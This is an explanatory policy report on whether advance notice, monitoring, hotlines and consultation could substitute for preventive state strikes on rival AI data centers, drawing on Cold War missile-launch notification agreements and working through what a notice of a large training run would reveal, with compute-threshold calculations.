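# Notification, monitoring, hotlines and consultation as alternatives to preventive strikes on AI projects

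## Why might a state attack a rival's AI project, and what could warning do about it?

A preventive strike on an AI project is an attack by one state on the data centers behind another state's most advanced AI work, intended to stop that state from gaining the capability it is building. No state has openly carried out such an attack, but between early 2025 and late 2026 the idea went from a theoretical paper on deterrence to the recommendations of a Washington think tank. Some proposals for making such strikes unnecessary draw on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other about missile launches, kept a direct line between their capitals and agreed on how their warships should behave near one another. In *warning arrangements* like these, rivals tell each other about, or let each other see, activities that might otherwise cause alarm.

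### What a strike would hit

Developers make an AI model in a *training run*, a computation that lasts days to months and produces a file of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. *Compute* usually means the chips and data centers that do the work, and engineers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes the current route to breakthrough AI as amassing these chips in massive data centers. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, training can take a cluster of more than 100,000 graphics chips, and a single run could soon draw up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city.

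A training run in progress therefore sits in a very large building with a very large power supply, which a satellite can find and a missile can reach. Once the run ends, the owner can copy the finished weights to other sites. A strike after that would destroy machines but not the model, though it may still hurt the owner, who needs chips to run the model for many users. So a state that intends to stop a rival has a reason to act before the run ends.

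A preventive strike is one made when no attack is imminent, because the striker fears what a rival will be able to do later, as when Israel bombed the unfinished Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981. A preemptive strike answers an attack that the rival seems about to launch. Writers on AI often confuse the two terms. Bombing a data center to stop a training run is nearly always preventive, because the run itself poses no immediate threat. The difference matters for warning because notices, inspections and talks take weeks to be of much use. A state worried about next year's AI model probably has weeks or months, while a state facing an imminent attack may have only hours.

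### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) made the best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects. It concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it alone might dominate all the others or, if it lost control of the system, cause a catastrophe that harmed them too. They argue that a rival would expect to lose its security either way, so it would rather sabotage the project than wait, and that sabotage is relatively easy. They conclude that every state will know that an aggressive bid for AI dominance will meet sabotage, and that this deters them all from making one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the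 mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act although no one has attacked, based on a judgment about what a computation in another country will produce. If that judgment is wrong, the state will have attacked a project that threatened no one.

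Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of actions a state might take against a rival's AI project. The first is espionage, to find out what the rival is training and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the model turns out worse than its makers expected. Open cyberattacks come higher up, for example on a data center's cooling or power. If those falter, leaders may physically attack the data centers, and the final step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

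They also list ways to keep the standoff from turning into war. States should communicate the escalation ladder to each other beforehand, so that a hacked cooling system is not mistaken for the start of a general attack. They should also build AI data centers far from cities and give each other enough transparency into them to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work. Such transparency is effectively a warning arrangement, so even on the view that threatened sabotage keeps the peace, rivals have to exchange a good deal of information.

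Some replies to the proposal conflated two claims that IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates. The descriptive claim is that rivals are already in this standoff by default. The normative claim is that governments should try to make the standoff more stable and more likely. One can accept the descriptive claim, and so worry about strikes, while rejecting the normative one. For simplicity, IAPS's analysis treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, but the same logic holds with the roles swapped. It also holds for Russia, which may have more reason to attack than China does because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. An arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone would not address Russia's fears.

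The likelihood of such attacks is disputed. It depends largely on the premise that whoever wins the AI race gains a permanent advantage, and belief in that premise can do harm even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two RAND analysts, see serious danger for the United States in an all-out race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, if the race is driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage. They propose an alternative, "AGI Rideout", which would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the state that comes first.

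### From theory toward policy

By December 2025, according to CNAS (2025), the policy debate ranged from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military "preemption" to ensure that no one builds AGI at all, though "prevention" is the better word for the latter. CNAS published its own long treatment, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), on August 27, 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive. For the analysis, he assumes that it is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States and China would then face.

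Stokes names five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of all these. He divides the rivalry into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. He recommends that the United States conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, though the executive summary does not mention bombing or missiles. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

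Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes blunter passages from the body of the report. In these, a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes writes that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins also quotes the observation that conventional munitions are enough to bomb a data center. In a passage that appears in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes calls missile and bomb attacks the "final option", the most dangerous one, with the highest risk of escalation.

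At an online event about a week after the report was published, Stokes urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government to start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. Press accounts tend to present these remarks as part of the report. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* attributes the point about intelligence to the report and only the point about the agencies to the event. Stokes, a former official at a think tank, has asked the government to study an option that he himself ranks as the most dangerous available. His request falls short of government policy, but it is much closer to government planning than a theory of deterrence is.

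Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, did not preserve this distinction. It presented the report as proof that American technology containment had slid into "fantasies of force", and wrote of a "preemptive strike". It stressed the think tank's ties to official Washington and warned that such ideas could become policy as people moved between think tanks and government. It also treated Stokes's remark at the event about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that the aim had always been to influence policy. In context, Stokes was drawing a comparison with officials of an earlier era, who had to learn how nuclear weapons worked before they could make policy about them. The commentary took a proposal to hold an exercise as evidence of hostile intent, even though no secret data center or ambiguous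 satellite photograph was involved.

Stokes does not treat talks and strikes as competing options. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) lists a commentary in which he and Daniel Remler urge President Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping. They argue that the two governments could agree on measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military innovation.

### The data centers that Iran hit

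The 2026 conflict in the Gulf showed that military strikes can disrupt data centers. Early in the conflict, Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding calls the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, affecting everything from banking to consumer services. On March 11, a strike on a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards and the Iranian army, interrupted their pay. The same day, an outlet affiliated with the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, including sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle.

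These attacks show that data centers are vulnerable, but they reveal very little about why a state would attack a rival's AI project. Iran was fighting a war and hit commercial infrastructure that belonged to American companies; it was not trying to stop a training run. The nearest case is a threat against the Stargate AI data center in the UAE (The Washington Times, 2026), but that was a threat to retaliate if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

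TechRadar seems too quick to take the Gulf strikes as a sign that bombing is fairly effective at neutralizing AI systems. Moderate damage to a cloud site can interrupt service for many customers, but a developer that loses a training cluster may still have saved copies of the partly trained model, and could resume elsewhere if it has the chips. A strike of that size might delay the project rather than end it. Iran also struck during a war that was already under way, whereas an American attack on a Chinese data center, or the reverse, could start a war between two nuclear powers.

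Harding points out that technology companies have security teams but no air defenses, and that a data center cannot move. She wants Washington to treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and to respond to the first test of that policy with decisive force. Such a policy might deter some attackers, but it would also make it more dangerous to misjudge what a data center is for, including one on foreign soil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of frontier sites as a strategic choice as well as a commercial one.

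### What warning could do

Diplomats use the term *confidence-building measures* for steps that reduce suspicion without limiting weapons or capabilities. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) give Cold War examples such as direct lines for nuclear crises, foreign observers at military exercises and exchanges of data on troop movements. For AI models, they propose crisis hotlines and the sharing of information about incidents, among other measures. They favor such measures because governments can adopt them easily and voluntarily, start small and change them as the technology changes, but they acknowledge that governments can discard them just as easily. They also expect states to resist agreements that demand too much transparency into national capabilities, and to resist limits on those capabilities even more.

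Four arrangements come up most often as alternatives to a strike on an AI project. Advance notice means that a state tells its rival before it begins a large training run, with enough detail about the run's size, location and purpose to keep the rival from guessing wrong. Monitoring means that the rival or a third party checks whether *declared sites*, the data centers a state has listed to the other side, match what the state has said about them. A hotline lets officials ask about an alarm or explain an accident within hours. Washington announced a US-Chinese channel for AI incidents in September 2026. A *consultation period* requires a state that has raised an alarm to talk for a fixed time before it may act. Some versions add a *standstill*, in which the accused state halts the disputed run during the talks. A standstill goes beyond confidence-building because it restricts what the accused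 state can do.

One way to compare them is by *decision time*: the time leaders have to deliberate, from understanding an alarm to the last moment at which a strike could still be ordered and succeed. If leaders understand the alarm on day *u*, the strike becomes useless on day *e*, and the armed forces need *p* days to prepare and carry it out, then

decision time = (*e* − *p*) − *u*.

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, and its owner copies the weights abroad on the last day. The rival's intelligence service notices the run on day 60 and needs ten days to work out what it is, so *u* is 70. The rival's forces need ten days to carry out a strike, so its leaders must order one by day 90. That gives them 20 days to decide. With a credible notice on day 1, they would have had nearly 90. The count starts when the service understands the run, because leaders can't deliberate about an alarm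 that nobody can interpret.

Extra days help only if leaders can use them to learn something reassuring, which depends on what they fear. Sometimes the fear is mistaken. American analysts might see a huge new data center in China and infer a sprint for AGI when its owner built it to serve chatbots. This risk is not small. Stokes, writing for CNAS, reads Chinese AI policy as a messy, still-developing mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a Chinese AGI "moonshot" in which participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind the program's timeline were true. They came away stressing how much the US government needs to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. When a fear is mistaken, a truthful notice that outsiders can check may be enough to correct it. Shoker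 and colleagues point out that in many past crises, misperception led to an escalation that neither side wanted.

But if the rival really is a few months from a system that could disarm its neighbors, an honest notice confirms the threat and reveals where and when the system will be ready. Leaders who had been arguing about whether the threat was real can then start planning an attack. More information does not help here, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its new power once it has it. Theorists of war call this the *commitment problem*.

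Leaders may also be right about a rival's training run but wrong about how much power it would bring. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically produce geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a bearable cost, which might not always work. Notice of a training run cannot settle whether it would. He adds that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. If so, a government could receive an accurate notice, inspect the site, consult for a month, and still not know whether its fear was justified.

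## What has advance notice of missile launches achieved?

States with long-range missiles test them regularly, and for the first few minutes a test can look much like an attack. Since the early 1970s, Washington and Moscow have therefore told each other about certain launches beforehand. The practice has outlasted every treaty that limited their nuclear arsenals, and other states have copied it.

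### What a notice tells the warning crew

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars then track the rocket as it climbs above the horizon. A crew has to judge from these signals whether an attack has begun. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast may take much less. Every minute the crew spends judging the signals leaves its leaders less time to decide.

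A notice tells the warning crew the launch date, the launch area and where in the ocean the missile should come down. If the crew then detects a rocket rising from that area and heading for that part of the ocean, it can match the rocket to the announced launch. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), says that notices let warning systems assess a launch in advance and then simply track it.

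The crew receiving a launch notice doesn't have to trust the sender. If a state announced a test as cover for an attack, its missile would leave the declared path, and the other side's own radars would show this within minutes. The protection is imperfect because the attacker would still have gained those minutes.

### The agreements

The first commitment to give notice was Article 4 of the Accident Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Each side promised to announce planned missile launches that would go beyond its territory in the direction of the other. This left out tests within a country's borders and tests over the ocean in other directions, and the article set no deadline for giving notice. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have covered somewhat more, but it never entered into force.

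In 1982, President Reagan proposed advance notice of all long-range missile launches, and the idea became part of the negotiations for a much larger treaty, START. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the two sides had already put very similar wording into the draft treaty when the Americans suggested, in mid-May 1988, taking the clause out and agreeing on it separately. The foreign ministers signed the separate agreement on May 31.

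Under the 1988 agreement, each side must announce every launch of an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it is headed. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). For a launch at sea the general area is enough, so a navy need not reveal exactly where its submarine is. The messages go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. The centers use a separate line from the leaders' hotline, and they exchange routine treaty messages rather than manage crises.

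The fullest history of the practice is by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. The main terms of the five agreements, as they and the treaty texts give them, are these:

| Agreement | Launches covered | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accident measures, 1971 | Launches beyond national territory toward the other party | "In advance", no set time |
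| US-Soviet launch notification, 1988 | All ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours; the notice stays valid for four days |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets of all subscribing states | No set time |
| India-Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles from land or sea | 72 hours before a five-day launch window |
| Russia-China, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in listed directions; space rockets | 24 hours; the notice stays valid for 14 days |

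Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 launch notification agreement since it took effect, which is good evidence that it is durable. It is much harder to show whether the agreement ever prevented a war, because when a crew correctly ignores a test launch there is no incident to report, and both governments keep most of the compliance record confidential.

The Hague Code has a weaker record. It is voluntary, and its 145 subscribers do not include China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran or Israel. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States had held back because it wanted to wait for a separate arrangement with Russia. In 2010 it agreed to announce its commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow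 Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*. There are no reports of either government lapsing under the 1988 agreement in those years. Each side in a two-party deal can see exactly what it gets in return for its notices, which is hard to see in a group of more than a hundred members, most of which launch nothing.

India and Pakistan also agreed that a test missile may not come within 40 kilometers of their border or land within 75 kilometers of it, so even a badly aimed test should not look like an attack. But the agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles or launches from submerged submarines. It also allows several launches in one launch window, which could deepen fears of an attack hidden among tests. Officials on both sides have told Alberque that the other side failed to announce some launches. Still, the agreement has remained in place through repeated crises.

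Russia wanted an agreement with China because China fires most of its ICBM tests north or northeast, toward Russian territory. Under the 2009 agreement, China must give advance notice of missiles that fly west, northwest, north or northeast, and Russia of those that fly east, northeast, south or southeast. Each must also confirm a launch within 48 hours of it. After the first five years, each may skip the advance notice for two launches a year, presumably to keep a few tests private. In 2020 they extended the agreement to December 2030. China therefore has no objection in principle to notifying another nuclear power of its launches.

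### The Norwegian rocket

The best-known failure of advance notice came on January 25, 1995, when Russian officers mistook a large research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Scientists had launched the rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never got to the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and the briefcase he could have used to authorize a nuclear response. The rocket came down in the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned.

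People still disagree about how dangerous this was. Some count it among the closest approaches to nuclear war because a president was considering a possible attack with only minutes to decide. Skeptics reply that nobody starts a nuclear war with a single missile, that relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good at the time, and that the radars soon showed the rocket heading away from Russia. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because Russian planners had long worried that one warhead exploding high in the atmosphere might blind their radars just before the main attack. The other two are stronger and suggest that the system had some margin for error that day, though it might have had less during a crisis.

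Even on the skeptical reading, the notice failed, because it never got from a ministry to a radar station. The 1988 agreement could not have helped, because Norway was not a party to it and the rocket was a research rocket, not an ICBM. A notice is useful only if it reaches the people who will see the signal, and the Risk Reduction Centers exist partly to make that delivery routine.

### The joint center that never opened

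The Norwegian incident strengthened interest in going beyond the 1988 agreement. In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton promised to share information about launches their warning systems detected. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support.

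A notice comes from the state that launches the rocket, but at the center each side would also have reported what its own sensors had detected. The first phase would have covered the two sides' long-range missiles, and later phases would have added shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries. Russian and American officers would have worked side by side, so a Russian officer puzzled by a rocket from Norway could have asked an American colleague about it.

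In December 2000 the two governments also signed a broader system of notices before and after launches. Neither plan came into operation. The agreement on the center needed a second agreement to carry it out, and talks stalled in 2001, when the new George W. Bush administration gave priority to missile defense. The two sides also disagreed over funding, taxes and liability. Russia then refused to start the new notices as long as the United States and NATO went ahead with missile defenses in Europe. In 2008 Bush told President Vladimir Putin that he was worried about test launches being misread, but there is no sign that they agreed on anything. Talks resumed under President Obama but made little progress, and the two sides gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

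The arguments about tax and liability probably mattered less than missile defense. If both governments had badly wanted the center, they could have found a way to tax its staff. Russia had promoted shared warning partly to weaken the American case for missile defenses, so it had less to gain once the United States decided to build them anyway. Negotiators in 1988 had saved the agreement on launch notices by separating it from a larger dispute about arms, but the planners of 2000 tied theirs to such a dispute. Alberque and colleagues conclude more generally that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail.

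### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree on Need for New Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed the same day to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. Launch notices did not depend on New START, although Korotchenko spoke of them as a New START practice that ought to survive the treaty. The 1988 agreement on launch notices has no expiry date, and neither does a 1989 agreement under which each side gives 14 days' notice of a major exercise with heavy bombers. The State Department said in 2025 that both remained in force independently of New START.

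The United States and Russia still seem to exchange launch notices. Russia said that it kept sending them after it suspended New START in 2023, and it notified Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in 2024. Since that launch was an attack rather than a test, the notice must have been meant to tell the Americans that they were not the target. In August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that it sends launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to the state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Russia's statements alone would not prove that the exchange continues, but neither side has publicly accused the other of stopping.

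China has no agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches. Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons. American intelligence might learn from a notice when and where to watch. Notices would draw attention to how often China tests missiles; in 2021 it tested more than the rest of the world combined. Beijing also fears that if encounters with the United States become safer, the Americans will take more risks near China's coasts. And in China's usual tests, the missiles do not fly toward the United States.

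China gave notice of its two recent missile tests over the Pacific. Before it fired an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometers in September 2024, the first such test over that ocean since 1980, it informed the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. On July 6, 2026, a Chinese nuclear submarine fired a missile into the South Pacific. New Zealand said the launch came two hours after China informed Pacific nations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026). A State Department official complained that Washington had received only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to The Straits Times' *China gave little notice, detail to US before July 6 missile test*.

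A few hours is much longer than the missile's flight, so in principle the warning crews could have known what was coming. The Norwegian case shows that the difference between two hours and 24 still matters, because the message has to get from an embassy or ministry to a radar station, perhaps at night or over a weekend, and the receiving government may want to ask a question first.

On August 11, 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Each notice would give the general class of the rocket and the launch window, area and direction. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political" and said that China's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it, according to *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), a news item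 on the Hague Code. Because China gives notice only when it chooses to, the United States cannot treat a missing notice as a sign that something is wrong, as it can under the 1988 agreement.

### Why it worked for missiles

Long-range launches are easy to define and hard to hide, because each begins at a particular moment, produces a plume that satellites can see, and is over within the hour. Advance notice depends on these features. The main agreements leave out cruise missiles, which fly low and are much harder to track. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan and crashed. India could not have given advance notice of an accident, but it also did not use its hotlines afterward, and it acknowledged the launch only two days later.

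Giving notice also places very little burden on the sender. A state that fires a missile into the ocean normally has to warn ships and aircraft to stay away, so much of the information is public already. China issues such warnings regularly, although it need not identify the hazard as a missile. The added burden is disclosing that it is one, which makes it easier for a rival to collect intelligence. Washington and Moscow, which were watching each other's tests anyway, could accept that more easily than Beijing can. Their attempts to share more than this had limited success. The START treaty of 1991 gave each side access to the measurements that the other's missiles transmitted in flight, but those rules lapsed in 2009.

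Finally, both sides could use their own satellites and radars to check a notice against the actual launch. The promise to give notice therefore had some value even in years when each government believed little of what the other said.

Advance notice addresses the narrow fear that a launch under way might be an attack. It does little about the fear of what the missile could do in a future war. Japan and Australia both knew about the July 2026 test in advance, yet Japan urged China to reconsider it and Australia called it destabilizing. The State Department objected to both the notice's lack of detail and China's nuclear buildup, and a perfect notice would have resolved only the first objection. The motive for a preventive strike on an AI project is closer to the second, a fear of what a rival is building. An AI training run also lacks a signal like a missile's exhaust plume, which would show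 a rival that the notice was true.

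## What could a state announce before a large training run?

From the outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so a state that announces a training run has to supply most of the explanation itself.

No two governments are known to exchange notices of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a detailed treaty that would require them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and they sketch a staged path to a ban. In the second stage, before any limits apply, the United States and China would tell each other about major training runs and releases above agreed sizes. Once a year they would also exchange confidential descriptions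 of their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centers. Neither side would reveal model weights or algorithms.

The finished treaty would require far more. Before any run above 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), a state would have to give an international body access to all the training code and data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve the run in writing. Most runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The inspectors could not take data away, but by studying a rival's code and data they would learn a good deal about how to build its model.

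A state that only wants to prevent a mistaken attack can reveal much less. But notices come one stage before limits in this sequence, so a government that opposes limits has a reason to refuse notices too.

### What each entry would give away

Suppose that an American developer plans to train a model for 60 days on 100,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. Washington's notice to Beijing might have eight entries:

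| Entry | Example | What it could reassure a rival about | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Coordinates; 100,000 H100 chips | The site's heavy power use has a declared cause | A target, and the size of the cluster |
| Start date | March 1 | The developer planned the jump in activity that day | The developer's product schedule |
| Expected length | 60 days | The finished model will not exist before late April | The last useful days for an attack |
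| Total compute | About 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The run is no great leap beyond earlier ones | The budget and, with other entries, the efficiency |
| Purpose | General-purpose commercial model | The run is not a weapons project | Commercial or military priorities |
| Safety tests planned | Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | The developer will look for dangerous abilities before release | What the developer thinks the model may be able to do |
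| Contact point | A government office with staff on duty day and night | Somebody can answer a question | Very little |
| Duty to report changes | Any new site, new purpose or long overrun, within 48 hours | The other entries still hold | Failures and delays |

A rival state can check some of these entries against one another. From the number of chips and the length of the run, its analysts can calculate how much computation the site could have done, and ask about any large gap between that and the declared total. The same comparison also reveals what share of the chips' capacity the developer uses, which competitors would like to know.

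The location of a commercial training run is not much of a secret, since the largest sites are hard to hide and many have had press coverage. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states might keep large quantities of AI chips in sensitive military data centers and be unwilling to let anyone track them. If notices covered only commercial runs, a rival would not be told about the military runs it had most reason to fear.

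The stated purpose is the hardest entry to believe. The largest runs usually produce general-purpose models, which an honest developer would have to admit could help with almost anything, including military work. The entry is more useful when the purpose is narrow. For example, a state could use it to explain a huge weather-forecasting run that might look alarming in a satellite photograph.

A developer could also attach evidence that a very large model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The EU's AI Act lets developers make this argument, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists benchmark results and scaling laws as examples of suitable evidence. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources spent on training it.

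A state could probably start most easily by announcing its planned safety tests. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that American and Chinese experts regularly share information, plans and research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, and leave any limits for later. Shoker and colleagues add that safety research is separate from performance research, so states can cooperate on the first while withholding the second. But a notice of safety tests can also reveal something about performance, since a developer that plans to test whether its model can break into a power grid presumably thinks the model might be able to.

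Launch notices have no close equivalent to the duty to report changes. During a training run of several weeks, machines fail, developers add chips and managers change plans. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the international body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports each one as it is made. A lighter rule might require a report only if the run moves to another site, takes on a new purpose, or overruns by more than a set margin.

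Either version would expose setbacks. A company that has just lost three weeks to a failed run will not want competitors or shareholders to know, and it may delay the report just when a rival is wondering why the site is still busy.

### What developers have already had to report

Two governments have required parts of this information from developers, so there is some evidence that developers can produce it.

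Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's text of *Article 52*. Developers can usually tell before the run is over because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the computing resources up front, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, would tie the duty to notify to the moment a developer commits resources to the initial training.

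The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules also apply to companies outside the EU that put models on the European market. American and Chinese developers with customers in Europe may therefore already have to notify a foreign authority of their largest models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply. The notice must include an estimate of the compute and the method used to make it, but a developer can leave out the site and the dates.

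The American rule required more but didn't last as long. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make companies report ongoing and planned training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the results of safety tests, and the measures protecting the models' weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

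Between them, the two rules covered the site, the compute, the plan to train and the safety tests. They are decent evidence that developers can fill in a notice, but poor evidence that governments would exchange notices. The Commission has no military that could attack a site, and a company that reports to its own government expects it to keep the report from foreign rivals. The US government would also need a new rule, or the companies' consent, before it had any information to pass on. Neither precedent shows that the Chinese government would collect the same data from its developers and send it abroad.

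### How quickly a run passes the threshold

Without a threshold, notices of small runs would overwhelm the two governments. The American threshold of 10²⁶ is convenient to test on the 60-day example.

Scher and colleagues put the speed of an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁵, for the 16-bit numbers that developers often use in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so assume that the cluster achieves 40 percent of its rated speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day. The cluster then performs

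100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

The cluster passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on the third day of training and reaches 10²⁶ after about 29 days. A cluster ten times as powerful would reach 10²⁶ in about three days.

The planned total therefore has to trigger the duty to report. If the duty arose only when the count reached 10²⁶, and the developer then had two weeks to file, the notice could arrive on day 43 of the 60-day run. The faster cluster would finish the same work in six days, long before its notice was due. To be useful to a rival, the notice must come before the run begins, preferably by a fixed number of days.

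The two sides would also have to agree on how to count operations. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer using 8-bit numbers could pass 10²⁶ operations in roughly two weeks. To avoid disputes, Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a forum where the two countries would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents and procedures for notifying each other of incidents. Notices of training runs would also need shared definitions, even of basic terms such as "run".

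An honest estimate of a training run's compute can still be wrong. Under the EU's guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30 percent either way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. For a run declared at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that margin allows anything from about 41 to 76 days of work on the example cluster. An EU regulator can accept that, but a foreign intelligence service that expected activity at the site to stop on day 60 might spend two weeks worrying about what else was running there.

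### What a compute threshold misses

Developers can plan and count compute, but it is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts the size of a training run as a proxy for danger for now but doubts that it will remain sufficient. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind published models, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that year, had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable. A rival notified of the compute used for each would have worried more about GPT-4.5, the less capable model.

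Reinforcement learning is part of the explanation. A developer has an existing model attempt many problems and adjusts it toward the attempts that succeed. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 largely in this way from an earlier model, V3. Scher and colleagues use rounded estimates of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total for R1, so turning V3 into R1 took roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, which the example cluster could do in seven hours.

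Both DeepSeek models fell below the European and American thresholds. Under a US-Chinese agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶, the United States would have sent notices in early 2025 and might have received none, because the largest American runs were near or above that figure while one of China's best-known models was at a twenty-fifth of it.

One fix is to count all the compute that has gone into a model since its first training, as the EU does when it applies its 10²⁵-operation threshold. The EU even counts compute used to generate artificial training data that the developer later discards. But every small adjustment to a model already over the threshold would then require a notice, and developers adjust their models all the time.

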